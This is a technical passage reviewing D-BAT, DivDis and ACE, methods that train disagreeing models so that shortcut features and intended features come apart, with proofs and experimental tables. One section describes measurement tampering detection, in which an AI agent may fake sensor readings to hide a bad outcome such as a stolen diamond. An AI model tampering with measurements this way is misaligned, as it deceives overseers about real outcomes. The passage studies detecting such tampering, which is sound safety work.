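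2. It selects the k examples with the highest value of the first quantity, T₀₁, and the k with the highest value of the second, T₁₀, where k is nr̄/2 rounded down.
3. It treats the predicted disagreement on these examples as if it were the correct labelling, and trains each head towards its own label.

The penalty is therefore

$$\frac1k\sum_{T_{01}}\big[-\log(1-p_1)-\log p_2\big]+\frac1k\sum_{T_{10}}\big[-\log p_1-\log(1-p_2)\big]$$

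The image experiments use batches of 64 target images, in which a bound of 0.5 selects 16 examples of each kind and a bound of 0.1 selects 3. The bound starts at 0 and rises after every epoch, so the heads begin with the few examples on which they already differ most.

This balanced form assumes that the two kinds of conflict are about equally common, which is often false. In the Waterbirds-CC target data, one kind makes up 40% of the examples and the other 10%. In CelebA-CC, a set of celebrity portraits where hair colour is the intended feature and gender is the other feature, the shares are 49% and 1%. A balanced bound of 0.1 requires 5% of each kind, so on CelebA-CC it would penalise the true pair of rules. For such datasets, Daniels and colleagues use an aggregated form, which ranks both kinds of disagreement together and selects the most probable cases regardless of kind.

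Examples outside the selection add nothing to the penalty. Daniels and colleagues hope this will keep the heads from disagreeing "artificially" on aligned examples. It removes the reward for such disagreement but doesn't penalize it.

### Which pairs score best

The table below gives scores for four pairs of predictors from the four-bit example, with a mix rate of 0.5. All four pairs fit the source labels equally well, so only the target penalties can separate them. The D-BAT and ACE scores assume each predictor gives its answer 99% probability, because complete certainty would make some of the logarithms infinite. The DivDis scores use only the labels and are in bits. The ACE scores use a bound of 0.5 and are averages over the selected examples.

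| Pair | Features | D-BAT | DivDis: mutual information | DivDis: label proportions | ACE, balanced | ACE, aggregated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S and C | different | 1.97 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| S and S XOR D | background in both | 0.02 | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| S and S XOR N | background in both | 1.97 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| C AND S, C OR S | shape and background in both | 1.97 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 2.32 | 0.02 |

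At this level of confidence, the lowest possible score is 0.02 for both D-BAT and ACE. We say a loss accepts a pair if no other pair scores lower on it.

D-BAT accepts only the opposite predictor. The true pair, the shape and background predictors, scores 0.02 on each conflicting example and 3.92 on each aligned one, because D-BAT penalizes agreement even when both predictors are right. DivDis rejects the opposite predictor, as Lee and colleagues intended, but the hidden-bit predictor ties exactly with the true one. ACE accepts both.

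The balanced form of ACE rejects the AND and OR rules because they disagree in only one direction. AND never outputs 1 when OR outputs 0, so the method can't find real examples for one of its two selections. It rejects a pair of simple cut-offs on blueness for the same reason, since the predictor with the lower cut-off predicts "waterbird" whenever the other does. The aggregated form lacks this protection, and Daniels and colleagues used it on the more realistic half of their test problems (Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC and a dataset of sentence pairs).

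If two candidate models fit the source labels equally well, changing the weight on the penalty can't change which one has the lower total loss, because the weight multiplies both penalties by the same number.

### D-BAT's theorem and the domain flag

By D-BAT's theorem, disagreement leads the second model to a different feature. This seems to contradict the table, but the two rest on different assumptions. The theorem is symmetric in the two features, so we can let the first model follow S, as in the table, and ask whether the second must follow C.

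The proof writes out the penalty for a first model that is completely certain of its answers. Only two inputs appear in it, a landbird on water and a waterbird on land, each with weight one half:

$$\tfrac12\big[-\log P_2(0 \mid C{=}0,S{=}1)\;-\;\log P_2(1 \mid C{=}1,S{=}0)\big]$$

P₂ is the probability that the second model assigns to the stated answer. The expression reaches its minimum of zero when the second model is certain of C's answers. Aligned inputs affect training only through a separate requirement that the second model agree with the first on source data.

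The theorem's wording is looser than this. It describes the unlabelled data as uniform over the combinations of C, S and label that never occur in the source data. Taken literally, these include aligned inputs with the wrong label, which would make up a third of the unlabelled data. A second model that was certain of the source labels would agree with the first on those inputs and incur an infinite penalty. So the proof needs a mix rate of exactly 1.

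D-BAT also needs the first model to follow a single feature. Reversing the answers on conflicting inputs turns S into C, but also turns AND into OR. If ordinary training produced the AND rule first, D-BAT would find the OR rule with zero penalty, and both models would use both features. Daniels and colleagues report that, in practice, D-BAT does poorly on datasets where neither feature is much simpler than the other, because the first model's boundary then tends to cut through the conflicting examples.

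As noted earlier, the domain flag D breaks the guarantee. C, S and D have eight possible combinations, and the source and conflicting target data contain only four of them. The theorem's conditions don't constrain the second model's answers on the other four, so 2⁴ = 16 rules satisfy the conditions, including both C and S XOR D.

A flag that reveals which dataset an image comes from can be easy to see. In one version of the digit-and-photograph task, Pagliardini and colleagues train on cars and trucks but take their unlabelled photographs from other categories, such as frogs and cats, so the objects themselves are a flag. A network could follow the digit on pictures with vehicles and reverse that answer on pictures with animals, which would minimize D-BAT's penalty.

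### The mix rate that each loss assumes

Daniels and colleagues ask when the true pair of concepts gives each penalty its lowest possible value. They call a loss with this property a proper scoring rule and prove three propositions for the case of two concepts.

D-BAT's penalty is zero only if the models are certain to disagree on every target example. Models that use the true concepts can therefore reach zero only if those concepts conflict on every target example, which means a mix rate of 1.

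For DivDis, the concepts must be independent on target data. Two yes-or-no concepts C₁ and C₂ are independent exactly when the mix rate equals

$$r^* = P(C_1{=}0)\,P(C_2{=}1) + P(C_1{=}1)\,P(C_2{=}0)$$

r* is the mix rate required for the two concepts to be independent. It is 0.5 if either concept splits the target data evenly, but can differ otherwise. When Daniels and colleagues set the mix rate of CelebA-CC to 0.5, r* was 0.59. The mix rate equaled r* only in the version with a mix rate of 0.75.

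For ACE, the bound for each kind of conflict must not exceed that kind's true share. If the bound is too high, ACE has to train the heads to disagree on some aligned examples.

The scores of the true pair, S and C, show how much this matters. They rest on the same assumptions as the earlier table, except that the mix rate varies.

| Mix rate | D-BAT | DivDis: mutual information | ACE, bound 0.1 | ACE, bound 0.5 |
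|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.53 | 0.53 bits | 0.02 | 3.70 |
| 0.5 | 1.97 | 0 bits | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 1 bit | 0.02 | 0.02 |

ACE with a low bound does better than the other two. But Daniels and colleagues point out that being proper is necessary but not sufficient for a loss to single out the true pair. Ordinary training on the source labels, with no target penalty, is also proper in their sense because the true concepts fit those labels perfectly, yet it does not constrain the target answers. A loss singles out the true pair only if it gives every other pair a strictly higher score, and none of the three does so when the network can use D or N.

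Away from its preferred mix rate, a loss can favor a pair of predictors that share a feature over a pair that don't, rather than scoring them equally. At a mix rate of 0.1, S and C have 0.53 bits of mutual information, while S and S XOR N (with N still a fair coin) have none. DivDis therefore gives a strictly lower loss to the second pair, even though both of its predictors use S. The opposite predictor has the lowest D-BAT penalty at every mix rate.

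### When the second model becomes the inverse of the first

Benoit and colleagues work out how each method behaves as the mix rate changes, using a version of the task with points in a square. The true rule depends on the horizontal coordinate and the shortcut depends on the vertical one. Both fit the source data, which fill two opposite quadrants. The models are straight lines through the centre, and the first model follows the shortcut. To compare the penalties fairly, they use a version of DivDis that trains its models in sequence, as D-BAT does.

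Their first proposition describes the second model that each method learns at two mix rates. When every unlabelled point is conflicting, D-BAT learns the true rule, while DivDis learns a diagonal line that uses both coordinates. When half of the points are conflicting, DivDis learns the true rule, and D-BAT learns the exact inverse of the shortcut. As the share of conflicting points falls from all to half, the DivDis line turns gradually from diagonal to vertical. At a mix rate of 0.75, their formula puts it at about 56 degrees from the horizontal.

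The source loss should exclude the inverse of the shortcut, which is wrong on every source example. Benoit and colleagues' proof that D-BAT still selects it assumes that the models are completely certain of their answers. The penalty is then infinite if the second model agrees with the first on any unlabelled point, so they conclude that D-BAT selects the inverse whatever the source loss and the weight α. This step works only if the source loss is finite. With the usual logarithmic loss, a model that is certain and wrong on source data also has an infinite source loss, so the proof doesn't establish which model has the lower total loss. Benoit and colleagues add that in practice, when models are less than certain, the result requires a large enough α.

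The bits show how large. Suppose the second model can compute any rule on C and S but cannot see D or N, the first model is certain of S, and the source loss and the penalty are both averages. On conflicting inputs there is no source label to respect, so the second model takes the answers of C. On aligned inputs the source labels pull one way and the penalty pulls the other. If q is the probability that the second model gives to the source label on such an input, and m is the mix rate, the part of the objective that depends on q is

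$$-\log q \;-\; \alpha(1-m)\log(1-q), \qquad\text{which is lowest at}\qquad q = \frac{1}{1+\alpha(1-m)}$$

At a mix rate of 0.5, this gives q = 0.95 for α = 0.1, 0.67 for α = 1 and 0.5 for α = 2. If the weight α is above 2, the second model gets the source data wrong and becomes the inverse of the first. Below 2, its most probable answers match C's, although it is less confident on aligned inputs than it should be. Pagliardini and colleagues used weights between one millionth and 1, whereas Benoit and colleagues used 5 in their digit experiments to see what the penalty does when training optimises it fully. Researchers who use D-BAT with a light weight on disagreement therefore need not expect an inverted model.

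Benoit and colleagues also repeated the task with a small neural network instead of straight lines. At mix rates of 0.75 and 0.5, the D-BAT penalty again conflicted with the source loss, and the second model misclassified some of its training data. This kind of failure is at least easy to notice because source accuracy falls.

The domain flag removes that warning. If the second model receives D, an aligned target photograph is no longer the same input as an aligned source photograph, so the accuracy and disagreement terms apply to different inputs. At any disagreement weight above zero, the model can learn S XOR D, which answers every source example correctly and reverses the first model's answer on every target example.

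### Many diverse models, none of them useful

Training more models does not guarantee that at least one of them is the intended rule. In their second proposition, Benoit and colleagues show that a collection can contain almost twice as many models as there are target examples, with every two models disagreeing on at least half of those examples, and still contain no model that is right on more than half of them.

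The proof borrows a Hadamard code, a set of strings of bits that communications engineers use because any two of them differ in at least half of their positions. Each string can stand for one model's answers on the target data. For four target photographs, the code has eight strings:

| Answers on four photographs | Same answers reversed |
|---|---|
| 0000 | 1111 |
| 0101 | 1010 |
| 0011 | 1100 |
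| 0110 | 1001 |

If the correct labels are 0011, removing that string leaves seven models. Any two of them differ on at least two photographs, so they count as diverse. Six of them are right on exactly two photographs, and the seventh, 1100, is wrong on all four. Reversing the seventh model's labels would recover the truth, but neither D-BAT nor DivDis includes such a step. If the correct labels are not in the code, we can flip the same positions in every string until they are, because this changes no distance between strings.

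The construction works whenever such a code exists for the number of photographs, as it does for powers of two. With 1,024 target photographs, it gives 2,047 diverse models, each with at most 50% accuracy. A flexible enough network can produce any of these patterns while fitting the source labels.

This is a statement about what can exist, not about what training is likely to find. Most strings in a long code look like arbitrary labellings of photographs, which a network would have to memorise. Benoit and colleagues draw the same distinction. They conclude that diversity alone is not enough, and that the success of these methods depends on the learning algorithm's preference for some rules over others.

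### How far learning biases can help

The best reply to all the constructions in this section is that, among the rules with the lowest loss, networks tend to learn the easier ones rather than one at random. A bird's shape may be much easier to learn than an XOR of the background with a speck on the lens. Pagliardini and colleagues likewise expect their method to find one of the few simplest rules that fit the data, and they don't claim that it explores every possible rule.

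Benoit and colleagues found some evidence for this by measuring how well the rules found by D-BAT and DivDis suit the network that learned them. For each rule, they labelled training data with it, trained two networks on those labels from different starting parameters, and checked how often the two agreed on new data. They report that the second models from both methods suit the network's biases. They had not assumed this, because the disagreement term could have pushed training towards rules that are hard to learn.

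The finding is evidence against the arbitrary labellings of the Hadamard code, but weaker evidence against the opposite predictor. Two networks that both follow the background agree on every photograph, so a high score shows that a rule is easy to learn but not which feature it uses. If the target photographs come from a visibly different camera, S XOR D may also be easy to learn. The network already has the background feature and only needs to reverse its answer when the colours look different, whereas C requires it to learn to recognise birds.

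Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that a conspicuous difference between the datasets, or a large network, can make their method fail. As a practical sign of this, larger networks in their experiments needed a smaller weight on disagreement. For a 50-layer network on tissue images from several hospitals, the best weight was one millionth. A lower weight weakens the pull towards any kind of disagreement, and it may keep the second model from changing good answers. But it does not favour the shape predictor over the opposite one, since both have perfect source accuracy.

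They ran into a similar difficulty when they tried to do without unlabelled data. In a two-dimensional toy task, they could create suitable inputs by shifting each training point slightly until the two models disagreed on it. This failed with images and deep networks, because a tiny change to the pixels is usually enough to make two networks disagree, whatever features they have learned.

Daniels and colleagues give a more specific reason why ACE should find natural features. Training on definite labels for the selected examples pushes the boundary between the two answers into regions of the network's internal space with few examples. They assume that the boundaries of human concepts also lie in such sparse regions, and cite the natural abstractions hypothesis, roughly the conjecture that different learning systems tend to learn the same concepts as people.

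This argument works against some of the constructions. If blueness varies smoothly over the target photographs, a cut-off at 0.5 runs through a dense region, and ACE should avoid it. The argument is weaker against the domain flag, because photographs from two cameras may form separate clusters with hardly anything between them, and a network could reverse its answers in that gap. The same is true of a hidden bit if photographs with and without the speck form separate clusters.

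One limitation that Daniels and colleagues list is that ACE is sensitive to the bound on the mix rate. They suggest training with several bounds and keeping the highest one that doesn't noticeably increase the loss on held-out data. This loss was a very strong signal of the true mix rate on their synthetic datasets and a moderately strong one on the realistic datasets, although they knew the right answer when they set the threshold for a noticeable increase. The procedure assumes that the heads run out of examples on which they can disagree. If the network can use the domain flag, its heads can disagree on every target example, and the held-out loss stays low for any bound up to 1.

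The other limitation they give is that the heads may learn to disagree by using unrelated features while still doing well on the source data, so disagreement alone is not always enough to find the intended rule. As a remedy, they suggest borrowing from domain adaptation, the study of how to carry a model over to a new distribution, and penalising differences between the network's internal representations of source and target data. This would make it harder to use D, which differs between the two datasets, or N, which is constant in one and varies in the other. But the combination of C and S also differs between them, because only the target data contain waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. A strong enough penalty could therefore lead the network to drop either the bird or the background, and the method needs both.

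## What disagreeing models were found to rely on in experiments

The training objectives don't guarantee that two disagreeing models use different features, but networks may learn different features anyway. Whether an experiment can show this depends on what it measures. Most report only the better model's accuracy on the intended label, such as the kind of bird. A few also check whether the worse model tracks the other feature.

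### What an accuracy figure can show

In the four-bit example, shape and background are independent on target data, so a rule that ignores the shape is right exactly half the time. A model with accuracy well above 50% therefore uses the shape. The table gives scores for several rules at a mix rate of 0.5. Worst-group accuracy is a rule's lowest accuracy on the shape label across the four combinations of shape and background.

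| Rule | Accuracy on shape | Accuracy on background | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| S | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| S XOR D | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| S XOR N | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| C XOR N | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| C AND S | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| C OR S | 75% | 75% | 0% |

An average accuracy of 75% could come from a model that uses only the shape but makes mistakes, or from one that combines shape and background without mistakes. Worst-group accuracy or accuracy on the background would distinguish the two. A score of 50% doesn't show that a model ignores a feature, since both hidden-bit rules score 50% on everything.

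When one label is more common than the other in a real dataset, a model can score above 50% without using any feature. Daniels and colleagues counted landbirds in 79% of the Waterbirds-CC target data and found the backgrounds evenly split. A model that answers "landbird" to every photograph would therefore score 79% on the birds but only 50% on the backgrounds, and its worst-group accuracy would be 0%.

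### Accuracy on the intended label

Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on three tasks with complete correlation. In the coloured digits task, each digit has its own colour in the source data and a random colour in the test data. The other two tasks join a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph, of clothing in one task and a vehicle in the other, and the intended label depends on the photograph. They also tested D-BAT on three less artificial datasets: the ordinary version of Waterbirds; Office-Home, which shows household and office objects in several visual styles; and Camelyon17, which has tissue images from several hospitals.

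D-BAT was run twice on most datasets, once with unlabelled data from the test distribution and once with unlabelled data from elsewhere. Each result is the percentage of test images for which the model gave the intended label.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled test data | Ordinary training, second setting | D-BAT, other unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3 | 90.2 | 27.1 | 90.1 |
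| Digit and clothing | 52.9 | 94.8 | 52.9 | 89.0 |
| Digit and vehicle | 50.0 | 73.3 | 50.0 | 58.0 |
| Waterbirds | 86.0 | 88.7 | – | – |
| Office-Home | 50.4 | 51.1 | 51.7 | 51.7 |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3 | 93.1 | 80.3 | 88.8 |

The coloured digits give the clearest result. Colour matches the digit in only about a tenth of the test images, so a model that relied on colour would score about 10%, close to what ordinary training achieved. The D-BAT model scored 90.2%, so it must have used the digit's shape for most of its answers. Because the first model relied on colour, the two models did use different features.

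The 73.3% on digits and vehicles is harder to interpret because it is close to 75%, the score of the AND and OR rules. The second model might use only the vehicle and often mistake a car for a truck, or it might recognise vehicles well but let the digit decide some cases. Pagliardini and colleagues report only accuracy on the vehicle. Accuracy on the digit would have helped distinguish these possibilities, as it would be near 50% in the first case and near 75% in the second.

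Accuracy fell to 58.0% when the unlabelled pictures contained frogs, cats and other categories instead of cars and trucks. This fits the earlier concern that the animals mark which domain a picture comes from. It also fits the simpler explanation that training networks to disagree about frogs does little to teach them to tell cars from trucks.

The coloured-digit experiments are good evidence that networks often learn the intended alternative even when they could satisfy the objective by detecting which dataset an image comes from. In the second setting, the researchers trained networks on the digits 0 to 4 and encouraged them to disagree on the digits 5 to 9 in random colours. A network could have told the two sets apart by shape and changed its colour code only on the unfamiliar digits, yet D-BAT still reached 90.1% accuracy. Ordinary training reached 27.1%, and guessing among five digits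 would give 20%.

Results on the natural datasets are weaker evidence about features, because nobody made a particular shortcut fully predictive in them. The gain on Office-Home is within the variation between runs. The gain on Camelyon17 is large, but the weight on disagreement there was only one millionth. At that weight, a target image pushes the model at most a millionth as strongly as a source image that the model gets completely wrong. That push could still matter late in training, when the model fits the source images almost perfectly, but the accuracy figure alone doesn't show which features it changed. DivDis also did well on Camelyon17, where Lee and colleagues report 90.4%, against 86.7% for the best other method they compared.

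Their most informative result on the intended label is that the better head reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4% on Waterbirds-CC. The better of an ordinary pair of models, picked in the same way, reached only 36.0%. An AND or OR rule would score 0%, as would a model that always answers "landbird". Because the better head is right on at least 82.4% of each group, moving the same kind of bird from one background to the other changes its share of "waterbird" answers by at most 17.6 percentage points. The background may still affect some answers, but this head relied mainly on the bird. The result doesn't show what the other head relied on.

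Each method also needed some labelled target data to identify the better model. Pagliardini and colleagues chose the model by its accuracy on a labelled validation set. For the synthetic tasks, the shortcut was random in that set. Lee and colleagues normally labelled the 16 photographs on which the heads differed most. With four labels, DivDis outperformed two methods that added 128 labelled target photographs to training. So a few labels can be enough to find the intended rule when one of the heads has learned it.

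### The effect of the unlabelled data

The earlier analysis predicted that D-BAT would work best when every target example is conflicting, and DivDis when half are. Benoit and colleagues tested this on digits and vehicles by changing only the mix rate of the unlabelled pictures. For vehicles, they always measured accuracy on a separate test set with a mix rate of 0.5. Each method did best near its predicted mix rate, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points at rates further away.

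These runs used high weights on disagreement, 5 for D-BAT and 50 for DivDis. The pattern remained when the researchers tried other weights and chose the best one for each mix rate, and when they added more models.

The effect was much smaller on CelebA-CC, where the intended feature is hair colour. This result is based on average accuracy on hair colour, using the version of DivDis that trains its models in sequence.

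| Mix rate of the unlabelled data | D-BAT | Sequential DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0 | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each method lost less than 2 points when moved from its own preferred mix rate to the other's. The large drop came only at a mix rate of 0, where hair colour and gender always agree and the unlabelled portraits contain no information that could separate them. The 30-point falls therefore show what can happen, but they don't estimate the usual loss.

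Daniels and colleagues ran a wider comparison, with six datasets and mix rates from 0.1 to 1. Their main score is more useful here because it averages accuracy on the intended label and on the shortcut, so a pair of heads scores well only if one head tracks the intended label and the other tracks the shortcut. They compared DivDis and D-BAT with two settings of ACE, one assuming that at least 10% of target examples are conflicting and the other assuming at least 50%.

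ACE with the 0.1 bound did best at a mix rate of 0.1, though its accuracy fell as the mix rate rose. ACE with the 0.5 bound did best at mix rates of 0.5 and above, but did poorly below 0.5. DivDis peaked at 0.5 and D-BAT at 1. This order matches the theory, and here holds for recovery of both features, not just the intended one. D-BAT's median score was low at every mix rate, probably because it has trouble with features of similar simplicity.

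On Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, scoring each label separately showed that the DivDis heads were more accurate on the intended label than on the shortcut, even though the source labels support both equally and ordinary training leads models to rely on the shortcut. Someone who looked only at bird accuracy would have concluded that DivDis had separated the two features better than it had.

### Does the other model track the other feature?

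Lee and colleagues checked directly which features their models relied on in two experiments. In their toy correlation test, which has three input coordinates, the DivDis models depended on different coordinates, while independently trained models used a roughly equal mix of all three. They also made heat maps of the image regions that influenced two heads trained on digits and vehicles. As expected, the maps highlighted the digit for one head and the photograph for the other, but this result comes from a single randomly chosen image.

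Daniels and colleagues ran a larger test on the ordinary Waterbirds dataset. They trained two heads on the bird labels alone, then measured how well one head predicted the bird and how well the other predicted the background. The figures below are averages over several runs.

| Method | Bird accuracy | Background accuracy | Worst-group bird accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |
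| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |

ACE and DivDis had almost the same bird accuracy but differed greatly in background accuracy. Background accuracy is more direct evidence of whether the two heads use different features, because one head can classify birds well whatever features the other uses. It also has a clear baseline, because a head that used only the bird would be right about the background in half of the evenly split test photographs.

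Half the test photographs are conflicting, so the ACE head must have followed the background on at least 81% of those to reach 90.7%, even if it was right about the background on every aligned photograph. For the DivDis head, with 72.9%, that minimum is only 46%. If the DivDis head was nearly perfect on aligned photographs, it followed the background on about half of the conflicting ones and the bird on the rest, which is close to what the AND and OR rules do. So ACE seems to have found one head for each feature, whereas DivDis found a good bird classifier and a second head that mixed the two features.

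The sum of the two accuracies also helps show whether the two heads answer differently. One answer can match both the bird and the background on an aligned photograph, but only one of them on a conflicting photograph, so no single model can total more than 150% on this test set. ACE with the 0.5 bound totals 183.5% and DivDis 163.9%, so the two heads must give substantially different answers in both cases. Ordinary training totals 147.8%, about what a single good model would score.

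Daniels and colleagues used labelled test data to match heads to labels. The background figure is therefore the accuracy of whichever head fits the background, not of a head they had identified in advance. Matching this way can raise the scores a little when the heads are similar, but it can't turn a bird classifier with 50% background accuracy into one with 90.7%. The matching matters more to someone who wants to use the models, because the experiment shows the pair contains a background classifier but not how to recognise it without labels.

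In the ordinary Waterbirds data, bird type and background also aren't completely correlated, so a rule that uses only the background gets about 5% of the source photographs wrong. The source loss therefore pushes both heads towards using the bird, which makes the bird easier to learn than in Waterbirds-CC and the background harder to learn. One of ACE's heads still relied on the background.

When Daniels and colleagues gave the second head real background labels, background accuracy rose to 92.4% for DivDis and 94.8% for ACE with the 0.5 bound. This shows that the networks could learn the background well, but because the second head was given the labels, it isn't evidence that disagreement led the networks to learn it.

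D-BAT's poor result calls for caution because Pagliardini and colleagues reported 88.7% bird accuracy on the same dataset. They used a disagreement weight of 0.0001 and 300 passes through the data, whereas Daniels and colleagues used a weight of 0.15 and five passes. The two groups also selected models differently. The poor result also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 19.4 points.

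Daniels and colleagues first tried to choose the D-BAT model by its total loss on held-out data, which gave extremely poor accuracy. They suspect that D-BAT had "overfitted" to the disagreement penalty. This would fit with the network having found an easy way to disagree that had little to do with birds, but they did not test which features it used. When they trained the first model on background labels, D-BAT reached 89.6% on birds and 91.8% on backgrounds. This supports their view that D-BAT works better when its first model relies on only one feature.

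### How much depends on the network

Benoit and colleagues kept the methods fixed and changed the network and its pretraining (the training it received before the task). The table shows some of their results on Waterbirds-CC. ResNet-50 is a standard image network, and a vision transformer is a newer design that divides an image into patches. MoCo-v2 and MAE are ways of pretraining on images without labels.

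| Network and pretraining | Ordinary training | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet labels | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% |
| Vision transformer, MAE | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% |
| ResNet-50, no pretraining | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% |

These are worst-group accuracies on the birds, so again they aren't direct evidence about a second feature. The best network beat the next best by about 10 points with D-BAT and about 21 with DivDis. DivDis with the labelled vision transformer did worse than ordinary training with the same network. ImageNet performance didn't predict the best network either, as the MAE transformer had the highest ImageNet score of those tested.

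The gap between the pretrained ResNet-50 and the one trained from scratch suggests that the disagreement penalty mostly helps a network use features it already has. ImageNet includes many kinds of bird, so a network pretrained on its labels probably starts with useful bird features. A network trained from scratch can easily learn the background but has to learn to recognise birds from a small dataset, and the penalty doesn't favour learning about birds over other ways of disagreeing.

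The 70.5% for DivDis is well below the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues reported with the same kind of pretraining. Benoit and colleagues switched off image augmentation (random changes to the training pictures) and used the standard copy of Waterbirds, whereas Lee and colleagues had rebuilt the dataset. The rerun doesn't show how much each change contributed to the gap.

With D-BAT, the best network reached 79.2% on Office-Home and the next best reached 61.9%. The best network already reached 75.9% with ordinary training, so most of this gap comes from the choice of network rather than from differences in how much disagreement helped.

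#### Reversing which network works

In another experiment, Benoit and colleagues showed that changing only the unlabelled data can change which network works best. They split the ten categories of CIFAR-10 photographs into two classes of five. They then compared D-BAT's performance on two networks, a ResNet-18 (a smaller relative of ResNet-50) and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple network without layers designed for images.

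They started with two artificial labellings of the photographs, one that the MLP learns easily and one that the ResNet learns easily. An automated search for labellings that suit a given network had produced them. They then did the following:

1. They chose about 12,000 source photographs on which both artificial labellings agreed with the true classes. Each network's first model should then follow the labelling that suits it.
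2. They chose about 24,000 unlabelled photographs on which the MLP's labelling was always wrong and the ResNet's was right half the time.
3. They made another unlabelled set with these roles reversed, and ran D-BAT with each network on each set.

| Unlabelled photographs | MLP | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| MLP's labelling always wrong | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| ResNet's labelling always wrong | 55.4% | 77.0% |

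The source photographs were the same in all four runs, but changing the unlabelled photographs reduced the better network's accuracy to barely above chance. This is expected from D-BAT's preferred mix rate, because the relevant mix rate depends on which shortcut the first model follows. The reversal was weaker when a vision transformer replaced the MLP. The transformer scored 76.4% and 68.1% on the two sets, and the ResNet scored 58.1% and 79.0%.

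The researchers measured accuracy only on the true classes, using held-out photographs with the same mix as the unlabelled set. The model is unlikely to have reached 89.2% by reversing the MLP's shortcut, although doing so would give the right answer on every such photograph. All the photographs come from the same collection, and the source and target sets differ only in whether the labellings agree, so a network would have trouble telling where to reverse its answer without learning something about the true classes.

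#### Adding more models

Training more models didn't make up for a missing feature. With the second-best network on Waterbirds-CC, the best D-BAT model had a worst-group accuracy of 57.1% whether there were two models or five. The third, fourth and fifth models scored about 45% each. DivDis's accuracy varied between 48.4% and 51.7% with no upward trend, and on Office-Home it fell slightly, from 55.9% to 53.1%.

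DivDis became less accurate on Waterbirds-CC when it had as many as 64 heads. Benoit and colleagues tentatively suggest that training no longer optimises the penalty well when it averages over so many pairs of heads. Lee and colleagues had found that 20 linear classifiers spread across the whole range of possible boundaries in a two-dimensional toy task. That result doesn't carry over to deep networks, which can learn far more rules.

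#### Rules that are easy to learn but wrong

The agreement scores described earlier measure how consistently two new networks learn a rule from its labels, but they are little help in identifying which feature the rule uses. On a CIFAR-10 task with a complete shortcut, the true classes scored 0.83 and random target labels scored 0.63. The rules found by D-BAT and DivDis scored 0.82 and 0.81, so networks learned them about as consistently as the true classes. But these rules matched the true classes on only 60.1% and 57.3% of test photographs.

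On Waterbirds, pretraining changed the accuracy far more than the agreement score.

| Model | Agreement score | Worst-group bird accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| D-BAT, no pretraining | 0.89 | 25.3% |
| D-BAT, pretrained | 0.86 | 59.1% |
| DivDis, no pretraining | 0.91 | 28.9% |
| DivDis, pretrained | 0.86 | 81.3% |

The learning bias that might keep disagreeing models from adopting arbitrary rules therefore exists, but it doesn't reliably lead them to the intended feature. Networks can learn many regular patterns that people wouldn't use to label the pictures. Benoit and colleagues didn't identify which features the low-accuracy rules relied on. The models may have used the original shortcut differently, combined several cues, or relied on some third pattern.

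### Telling real success from faked measurements

Daniels and colleagues also tried ACE on measurement tampering detection, where the shortcut is a set of measurements. For example, if a camera and other sensors indicate that a diamond is still in its vault, a model has to distinguish whether the diamond is there or someone has tampered with the sensors to hide a theft.

The source data come from trusted situations, where the measurements are always accurate. The outcome is therefore good exactly when all measurements are positive, just as the bird type always matches the background in Waterbirds-CC. In the target data, an AI agent may have faked the measurements. About 10% of these untrusted examples are fake positives, in which all measurements are positive but the real outcome is bad.

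The agent never tampers when the outcome is good, so the two concepts can conflict in only one direction. ACE therefore trains one head to predict "bad" and the other "good" on the examples where this conflict seems most likely. Because the direction is fixed, the researchers didn't need test labels to tell which head should track the real outcome.

The experiments tested language models with 350 million and 1 billion parameters on two datasets, Diamond in a Vault and Generated Stories, using eight random seeds. The score, AUROC, is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

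A specialised detector scored highest on both datasets, with 0.985 on the diamond task and 0.961 on the stories. It learns signs of tampering from cases where the measurements contradict each other. ACE came within 0.01 of it on the diamond task and clearly beat the simpler baselines on the stories. DivDis also beat the baselines but did worse than ACE, especially on the stories. ACE and DivDis, unlike the specialised detector, didn't use the individual measurements from the untrusted data, so they might still work if an agent's tampering attempts never partly failed.

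Every example in this comparison has positive measurements, so a high score shows that the head uses something beyond the measurements' results. It doesn't show that the head has learned to recognise a good outcome, because the examples with bad outcomes are exactly the ones with tampering. A head that detected signs of tampering would get the same score as one that detected whether the diamond was there. Separating the two would require examples with both tampering and a good outcome, and the datasets contain none.

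The untrusted examples are also generally harder than the trusted ones. Daniels and colleagues note that this could lead the heads to disagree even where the outcome and measurements match. The heads would then be using difficulty to distinguish untrusted examples from trusted ones.

### Gains from combining models that use shortcuts

Sometimes researchers average the answers of several models instead of choosing one. This can improve accuracy even if none of the models uses the intended feature. Suppose three models follow three different shortcuts, each of which gives the right answer on 70% of target examples, independently of the others. A majority vote is right on

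$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 78.4\%$$

of the examples. Three models that all follow the same shortcut would stay at 70%. So varied shortcuts can be useful even when every member of the ensemble often errs.

But the gain comes from models making errors on different photographs, which they can do while using the same features. If three models all use the bird's shape, and each reverses its answer on an independently chosen random 30% of photographs, their majority vote is also right 78.4% of the time. An ensemble's accuracy therefore can't show whether its members use different features.

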